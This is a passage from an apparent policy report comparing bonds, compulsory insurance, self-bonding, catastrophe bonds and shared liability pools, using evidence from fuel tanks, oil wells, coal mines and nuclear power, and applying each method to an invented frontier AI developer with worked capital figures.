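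Private insurers charged less for tanks that were less likely to leak, which gave owners a reason to replace old steel ones. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, found that the share of tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% in Michigan relative to neighbouring states that kept their funds. Over eight years this prevented more than 3,000 leaks, which would have cost about $400 million to clean up. The study compares two kinds of cover, so it shows the benefit of pricing by risk but provides little evidence on the benefit of requiring cover.

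Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) come closer to that second question in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* They argue that fines do too little to deter small station owners, who can escape them through bankruptcy. According to Boomhower, they also found fewer leaks in seven states after tank owners had to buy private insurance, but they had only state totals.

The evidence on whether the insurance pays for clean-ups is weaker. In a 2011 study, the EPA read 25 tank policies and found that 22 excluded losses caused by breaking environmental laws. None of the four large insurers it approached would supply data on how often they refused to pay. The best data it could find came from a 2009 Michigan survey. Of 20 station owners who had made a claim, ten said the insurer paid in full, three in part and seven not at all. Only 62 of the 556 owners surveyed replied,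 and those with a grievance may have been more likely to do so. The EPA did not conclude that insurers were systematically refusing claims, but the court cases it reviewed took three to eight years, and some owners delayed the clean-up during the dispute.

Michigan's Underground Storage Tank System Cleanup Advisory Board concluded in *The Report* (2013) that private insurance was "not the best method" of protecting health and the environment, and asked for a return to a public fund. Six of the board's nine members came from fuel companies or their trade associations, which would gain from subsidised cover. The report also describes a danger of public funds. Michigan had kept collecting the fuel fee that paid for the old fund, about $50 million a year, and spent some of it on unrelated programmes, including checks on the accuracy of petrol pumps.

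Oil tankers came under a similar rule after the *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska in 1989. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 raised shipowners' liability and made them prove that they could pay up to its limits. The Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. Oil Spill Law to Cause Growing Tanker Problem* reported that insurers might boycott US ports. The shipowners' mutual clubs refused to issue the guarantees, but new specialist companies began selling them before the rule took full effect at the end of 1994, and oil shipments continued. That supports Trout's expectation that a compulsory rule can create a specialist insurer, though tanker owners already had spill cover from their clubs.

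Oil spills in US waters became less frequent after the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Statistical studies attribute the decline to both the higher liability and the double hulls that the Act phased in, so it is unclear how much the requirement to prove ability to pay contributed.

### Bonds that cover a fraction of the clean-up

On federal land, the minimum bond for all of an operator's oil and gas wells in one state stayed at $25,000 from 1951 until 2024. In 2018 the bonds averaged about $2,100 a well, while the Government Accountability Office put cleanup costs at $20,000 to $145,000 a well. The Bureau of Land Management raised the minimum to $500,000 per state in 2024, and the Taxpayers for Common Sense fact sheet *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2026) still gave that amount in July 2026. The previous edition (Taxpayers for Common Sense 2025) put the average cleanup cost at $71,000 a well. At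 that cost, the new minimum covers about seven wells, and an operator with 100 wells would face a bill of $7.1 million.

State rules are often no better. In *Managing Environmental Liability*, Ho found that in 11 of 13 states, bonds did not cover the average cost of plugging an abandoned well. *Fueling Failure*, by the campaign group Public Citizen, examined the largest oil and gas bankruptcies from 2018 to 2020. The companies had $281 million in bonds against environmental liabilities they themselves estimated at $1.6 billion. In 2021 Congress set aside $4.7 billion to clean up abandoned wells.

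Even Texas had a record backlog of more than 11,000 abandoned wells in April 2026, and more than 159,000 inactive ones, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026). This is consistent with Boomhower's results, because a law that slows abandonment does not plug the wells companies have already left. The top blanket bond is also the same for any number of wells above 100, so under the 2001 schedule a company with 2,000 wells would post $125 per well.

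Bond amounts became too low even though any plugging contractor could have quoted a price for the work. One reason is that legislators set them in dollars and did not adjust them. The $25,000 set in 1951 would be roughly $300,000 at today's prices. Davis's *Modernizing Bonding Requirements for Natural Gas Producers* traces federal bonding law to the 1920s. *Financial Assurance by State or Province*, a 2016 IOGCC survey prepared for a group of oil-producing states, shows that Alabama had last revised its bonds in 2000. Weber's *Bonding Requirements for Oil and Gas Wells in Pennsylvania* (2021) recommends reviewing the amounts every two years and ending blanket bonds and caps.

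Low bonds also benefit people who can lobby for them now, while the taxpayers who will eventually pay may not have heard of the problem. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* describes how large companies take most of the profit from an oil field and then sell the ageing wells, which pass to smaller and smaller companies. By the time a well needs plugging, its owner may have few assets left to lose.

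The longer a regulator waits to raise a bond, the harder it becomes. Suppose a struggling company with 100 old wells has posted $500,000. If the regulator demands the full $7.1 million, the company may close and abandon every well at once. Leaving the bond alone for another year is easier, but the wells keep aging.

Despite these failures, Boyd (2001) reviewed US rules in *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations* and concluded that they significantly improve both deterrence and the recovery of clean-up costs. The Texas evidence supports the conclusion about deterrence for small companies.

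### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

Since 1977, US law has required coal companies to post a bond large enough for the state to restore the land if they do not. But it also lets states accept self-bonding, in which a company that passes tests of its financial health gives only its own promise, without collateral or an outside guarantor. This saves a healthy company the cost of premiums, but it leaves the state with a claim only on the same company whose default the bond is meant to cover.

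Three of the largest coal companies went bankrupt within nine months: Alpha Natural Resources in August 2015, Arch Coal in January 2016 and Peabody Energy in April 2016. Together they had made more than $2 billion of these promises. Wyoming held $411 million of Alpha's promises and accepted a priority claim of $61 million. It held $486 million of Arch's and accepted a priority claim of $75 million.

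Taxpayers did not have to pay, because the mines kept operating and outside bonds eventually replaced the companies' own guarantees. The financial tests had still failed, since they relied largely on past accounts and falling demand for coal weakened several companies at once. In 2018 the GAO recommended that Congress end self-bonding. A rule that let rich AI developers guarantee themselves or use captive insurers would have the same weakness, because a large AI accident could damage several developers at once.

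### Do insurers make their clients safer?

In the Michigan and Texas cases, the people selling cover knew roughly what made a customer dangerous. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that AI insurers would be like cyber insurers, who largely have not known this.

Companies had no general duty to report most cyberattacks, so insurers had little data on how often attacks happened or what they cost. Insurers mostly assessed clients with long questionnaires, which might ask whether a company used encryption but not whether it had set it up properly. As a result, they based most premiums on a client's revenue or industry. A client that spent more on security usually paid about the same, and an insurer that insisted on a closer inspection risked losing the client to a less demanding rival.

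Insurers also had trouble learning which precautions worked. After an attack, the lawyers they supplied to oversee the investigation sometimes did not want missing safeguards recorded, in case the victims sued. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore expect AI insurers to do more to reduce their clients' legal exposure than to reduce the danger, and prefer mandatory incident reporting, partly because it would give insurers better data.

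Trout draws more hopeful lessons from nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers, the liability pool, bases its prices partly on site inspections. The owners' mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry founded after the Three Mile Island accident. The institute inspects and rates plants, and the mutual considers those ratings when it sets premiums. Serious incidents at US reactors have become much rarer since the accident. But the government regulator tightened its rules in the same years, and nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the insurers.

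Trout and the two sceptics largely agree on what an insurer needs to improve its clients' conduct, but disagree about whether insurers of frontier AI could have it.

| What the insurer needs | Cyber | Nuclear | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A close view of what the client does | Mostly questionnaires | Site inspections | Possible if the law or the policy requires access |
| Knowledge of which precautions work | Thin evidence | Decades of reactor engineering | Some for security, little for misuse or loss of control |
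| Enough money at stake on each client | Often not | $500 million a site | Yes, under a mandate with a high limit |
| Freedom to be strict without losing the client | Rarely | Yes, with one pool and one mutual | Only with a pool or a mutual |
| A danger that changes slowly | No | Mostly | No |

Trout's narrow mandate could supply the access, the money at stake and the freedom to be strict, but it could not by itself show which precautions work or slow the technology down. A mutual could pay for research on precautions, as Trout proposes, but would have to charge its members and set safety standards before it had the results.

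The two sides also expect insurance to help in different cases. Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers could build good models of driverless car crashes, because those crashes are public and frequent enough to count. Trout expects compulsory insurance to add least when a company's own customers get hurt, because the company already loses business when that happens, and most when a catastrophe harms people who aren't its customers. Both could be right, since insurers may find it easiest to price the harms that companies already have good reasons to prevent.

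### Who leaves, and what the collateral costs

Boomhower's model also shows that a bond can drive out a company that could pay for all the damage it caused and still make a small profit. The bond's seller has to charge enough to cover its own costs as well as the expected claims, and the company may have to tie up collateral at a low return. These extra costs could exceed the company's profit.

The collateral would probably cost an AI company more than the bond fee. A bond seller might charge a developer it trusted 2% a year, which is $40 million for a $2 billion bond. It could ask a developer it did not trust to post the whole $2 billion as collateral. If that money earned 4% in government debt while the developer's owners expected 12%, posting it would cost them $160 million a year. That would be about 0.05% of the $350 billion that Google's parent company took in during 2024, but 80% of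 revenue for a start-up that took in $200 million a year.

In Texas, most of the departing companies' production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Thousands of producers remained, and oil sells at a world price, so losing a few hundred small sellers posed little risk to buyers. Frontier AI has perhaps five leading developers. If a bond requirement drove out one or two, the rest might find it easier to raise prices, and governments would have fewer alternatives if one behaved badly.

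Size is also a worse guide to safety in AI than in drilling. Large Texas drillers had enough assets to make them careful, but the largest AI developers build the systems that could do the most harm, and some of those harms would exceed even their assets. A rule that applied only to frontier developers would exempt small companies that build on other people's models, but it would still deter anyone who wanted to become a frontier developer.

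### From wells to frontier models

The fuel-tank evidence applies best to ordinary AI losses. Thousands of businesses use AI agents for similar tasks. An insurer could give a discount for features it can verify, such as a rule that a person must approve any payment above $1,000, and then use later claims to test whether the discount was justified.

Bond sellers would have much less information about the risks of frontier developers. In Texas, they could look at a company's finances and record of violations and compare it with thousands of others. With five developers and no catastrophes, a bond seller could judge which developer was likely to run out of money, but not which was likely to cause a disaster.

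The Texas bond also enforced a definite duty. The owner clearly had to plug the well, and the state knew where each well was and what a properly plugged one looked like. It is often unclear whether an AI developer owes anything. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that compulsory insurance would stop tracking risk if companies were not liable for the harm. An insurer that expected courts to blame the user would charge even a careless developer very little.

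An AI bond would probably be even more likely than a well bond to end up too small. The $25,000 minimum for well bonds lasted 73 years even though critics could compare it with the price of plugging a well. Nobody can produce such a price for a biological attack, so it would be hard to refute an industry's argument that $500 million was too much. The law could at least raise the amount automatically with inflation and require a review every two years, as Weber recommends for wells.

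A driller gets its bond back after plugging its wells, but a developer that has released a model's weights can never recall every copy. The regulator would have to either hold the bond indefinitely or return it while people were still using the model. The rule would also have to cover sales. If a developer could get its bond back by selling an old model to a financially weaker company, the model could end up like the ageing wells, with an owner who could not pay for the damage.

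## What each method would require of one AI company

This section applies each method to an invented frontier developer with $30 billion in yearly revenue. In five years of business, its largest loss has been a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, the same size as Anthropic's. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that an AI catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*), and this example assumes the same is true for the invented developer. Depending on the method and its assumptions, a law could require anywhere from zero to $267 billion of capital.

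### The 99.9% quantile

Suppose a regulator defines a catastrophe as any event that costs at least $1 billion, the property-damage threshold in the Future of Life Institute's model bill. The tail then depends on p, the yearly chance that the developer causes a catastrophe, and a, which sets how quickly larger catastrophes become rarer. The chance that a catastrophe costs more than x billion dollars is 1 ÷ xᵃ, the same power law as in the example of bank losses. One catastrophe in 32 costs more than $10 billion if a is 1.5, and one in five does if a is 0.7.

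In any year, the chance of a loss above x billion dollars is therefore p ÷ xᵃ. Setting that equal to one in a thousand and solving for x gives the 99.9% quantile:

x = (p ÷ 0.001)^(1 ÷ a)

If p is 1% and a is 1, the developer must hold $10 billion. Other values give very different amounts, shown here in billions of dollars.

| Yearly chance of a catastrophe (p) | a = 1.5 | a = 1 | a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
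| 0.05% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2% | 1.6 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 10 | 27 |
| 5% | 14 | 50 | 267 |

The calculation allows for at most one catastrophe a year and leaves out smaller claims. No existing data can show which cell is right, since five years would usually pass without a catastrophe even if the annual risk were 5%.

The regulator also has to decide whether to count the copyright settlement, because it cost more than $1 billion. One such loss in five years suggests that p is about 20%, and if a is 1, the requirement becomes $200 billion. Similar losses could recur, since Anthropic's settlement left the underlying legal question open and copyright cases are pending against OpenAI and Meta, according to EconoFact. But a copyright settlement is poor evidence about catastrophes, and without it the developer has no large losses to estimate from.

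The requirement under expected shortfall would still depend on a. With p at 1% and a at 1.5, it would be $14 billion, three times the quantile. With a at 1, it would also depend on the legal cap on losses, and would be $33 billion with a cap of $100 billion and $56 billion with a cap of $1 trillion.

### A percentage of token revenue

Peter Chatwell, the former trader who proposed a reserve on token revenue, would set it at 20% to 35% in the top tier, for highly capable systems that nobody can verify. If all $30 billion counts as token revenue, the developer would have to hold $6 billion to $10.5 billion. In the middle tier, at 5% to 10%, it would hold $1.5 billion to $3 billion. Moving down a tier would free $3 billion to $9 billion, saving $210 million to $630 million a year if capital costs 7 percentage points more than debt, as in the earlier examples.

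The top-tier range includes the $10 billion quantile, but the method does not ensure that it will. A $6 billion reserve meets the 99.9% standard if p is 1.4% and a is 1.5. If a is 0.7, the same reserve meets it only if p is at most about 0.35%.

### Buying $2 billion of cover

Trout's proposed insurance mandate starts at a coverage limit of about $2 billion. Insurers mentioned to Trout annual premiums of 6% to 10% of the limit. At those rates, the developer would pay $120 million to $200 million a year, or 0.4% to 0.7% of its revenue, which supports Trout's view that the leading developers could afford the premium.

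Finding a seller is the harder problem. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. The developer might therefore buy $500 million of cover for $30 million to $50 million a year and be unable to buy the other $1.5 billion. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if they share data and standards, but they mean cover for ordinary failures of AI agents, not for a developer's catastrophes.

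An insurer that did sell the policy could price it without knowing much about a, because every catastrophe in the example costs at least $1 billion and the insurer never pays more than $2 billion. With p at 1%, its expected claims are $16 million a year if a is 1.5 and $18 million if a is 0.7. With p at 5%, they are $79 million to $89 million, or 40% to 74% of the quoted premium. Insurers usually pay out 40% to 60% of premiums in claims, so the quoted premium would suit a yearly risk of a few percent.

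### What $10 million buys in catastrophe bonds

Reti and Weil assume that a developer might pay $10 million a year for a catastrophe bond with a coupon of 10% to 14%. At those rates, $10 million would buy $71 million to $100 million of cover, which is at most about a third of 1% of the developer's revenue. To get the same $2 billion of cover as under Trout's mandate, the developer would have to pay $200 million to $280 million a year.

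Those coupons assume an expected loss of 2% a year. If any catastrophe costing at least $1 billion wiped out the bond, the expected loss would instead equal p. With the same allowance for risk, $10 million would buy $143 million to $200 million of cover if p were 1%, and $29 million to $40 million if p were 5%.

### A $1 billion disaster or a $100 billion one

A regulator could instead choose a disaster scenario and require the developer to hold enough capital to cover its full cost. The earlier example, in which a model fails for 10,000 business customers at once, would require $1 billion. A much worse scenario, such as an attack on critical infrastructure, might require $100 billion. Funding $1 billion with capital instead of debt would cost the developer $70 million a year, or 0.2% of its revenue, and funding $100 billion that way would cost $7 billion a year, or 23%.

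The power law does little to help the regulator judge whether $100 billion is excessive. If p is 1%, the yearly chance of a disaster that large is one in 100,000 when a is 1.5 and one in 2,500 when a is 0.7. Published scenarios also differ in what they count. Trout collected estimates of a US cyber catastrophe that ranged from $23.8 billion of insured losses to $1.1 trillion of economic losses over five years. He suggested that such estimates may agree to within a factor of ten once their definitions match.

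The larger requirement increases compensation for victims far more than it increases the developer's incentive to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose the developer can halve p from 1% to 0.5%. With $1 billion at stake, this saves it an expected $5 million a year. With $100 billion at stake, it saves $14 million if a is 1.5, $28 million if a is 1 and $55 million if a is 0.7. The incentive grows only about 3 to 11 times when the money at stake grows 100 times, because most catastrophes in the model are much smaller than $100 billion. Trout similarly expects extra liability beyond some level of damage to have little effect on firms' safety efforts. The larger requirement would strengthen the incentive more for a precaution that mainly prevents the very worst disasters.

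### A bill shared by five developers

Assume that five equally large developers each buy $500 million of insurance and promise up to $4 billion more if any one of them causes a disaster. The $4 billion is an assumption, chosen to give a $20 billion pool.

- After a **$10 billion disaster**, the responsible developer's insurer pays $500 million. The other $9.5 billion, split five ways, costs each developer $1.9 billion.
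- After a **$100 billion disaster**, the insurer and the pool together pay $20.5 billion. The remaining $79.5 billion falls on the responsible developer's other assets, the victims or the government.

Before a disaster, each developer pays only its insurance premium. If all five have a p of 1% and a is 1, the promise costs each developer about $35 million a year on average.

If yearly payments were capped in proportion to the nuclear industry's limit, each AI developer could spread its $4 billion over more than six years, paying about $625 million a year. A court might also have to decide who gets paid first. NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains that payouts above 15% of the nuclear funds require a plan approved by a federal court. For a $20 billion pool, that threshold would be $3 billion.

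### The six methods compared

| Method | Requirement for this developer | What someone must know | Who supplies it | How the developer could game it | After a first disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% quantile | Nothing to $267 billion | p and a | The developer's model, with a supervisor's approval | Estimate p below 0.1%, or assume a thinner tail | It can jump for every developer |
| Token-revenue reserve, top tier | $6–10.5 billion | Revenue and safety tier | Company accounts and outside testers | Book sales as something else, or repeat tests until one goes well | It falls if sales fall, unless the developer moves up a tier |
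| Insurance mandate | $2 billion of cover for $120–200 million a year | The limit and a price | The legislature sets the limit, insurers the price | Hide bad results, or pick an incurious insurer | The price jumps, or insurers withdraw |
| Catastrophe bond | $71–100 million of cover for $10 million a year | Expected loss and a trigger | Investors and the specialists who advise them | Write a trigger that almost never occurs | The next bond costs more or finds no buyers |
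| Named disaster | $1 billion or $100 billion | The cost of the disaster | The regulator | Lobby for a milder scenario | It stays the same until the regulator chooses a new scenario |
| Shared bill | Up to $4 billion, due afterwards | The number of members and the cap, then the damage | The legislature, then the courts | Lobby for a low cap, or move assets out of reach | The bill arrives, perhaps when members are weakest |

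The cost per dollar of cover varies much less than the amounts required. In these examples, capital costs 7 cents a year per dollar, insurance 6 to 10 cents and a catastrophe bond 10 to 14 cents. But only insurance and bonds put outsiders' money at risk.

### Which design choices matter most

A fixed scale and an assessment after the event change the result most, because neither uses p or a. The Basel Committee's current formula for operational risk illustrates the effect of a fixed scale. The developer would need 12% of its first $1 billion of revenue and 15% of the other $29 billion in capital, or about $4.5 billion, if revenue is used as the formula's measure of income and dollars are treated as euros. The formula's adjustment for past losses barely changes this, because $1.5 billion over five years is almost exactly the level at which the formula makes no adjustment. If the developer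 caused a $10 billion disaster the next year, the requirement would rise to about $8.1 billion.

The quantile would change much more sharply after a catastrophe, even one at another company. Suppose a rival causes a $10 billion loss. Five developers with five years of business each have 25 developer-years of experience in total, so one catastrophe suggests that p is 4%. With a at 1, the invented developer's requirement would rise from $10 billion to $40 billion. If the regulator also estimated a from that single loss with the standard formula, 1 ÷ ln(10), a would be 0.43 and the requirement would be about $4.9 trillion. If the rival had caused a $2 billion loss instead, the same method would give $13 billion.

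**Assessments after the event** raise the money available for one disaster from $2 billion under the insurance mandate to $20.5 billion. A developer that held $20 billion of capital by itself would pay an extra $1.4 billion a year in funding costs. But if the disaster bankrupted the responsible developer and one rival, the pool would fall from $20 billion to $12 billion.

**A ban on captives** would not change the $2 billion mandate, but it would determine whether any outside money backs the coverage. OpenAI has considered insuring itself from roughly $60 billion of investors' funds, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds to cover multi-billion-dollar AI lawsuits*. If the invented developer could meet the mandate through a captive holding $200 million, its cost would be about $14 million a year instead of $120 million to $200 million.

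**A floor** mainly limits what the developer gains from a low estimate. Without one, if a is 1, a developer that persuades its supervisor that p is 0.09% instead of 1% cuts its requirement from $10 billion to zero and saves $700 million a year. A $5 billion floor halves that saving. It also raises every amount in the quantile table that is below $5 billion, but it doesn't lower the $267 billion figure. Only a cap would do that, and the legislature would have to choose the cap as well as the floor.
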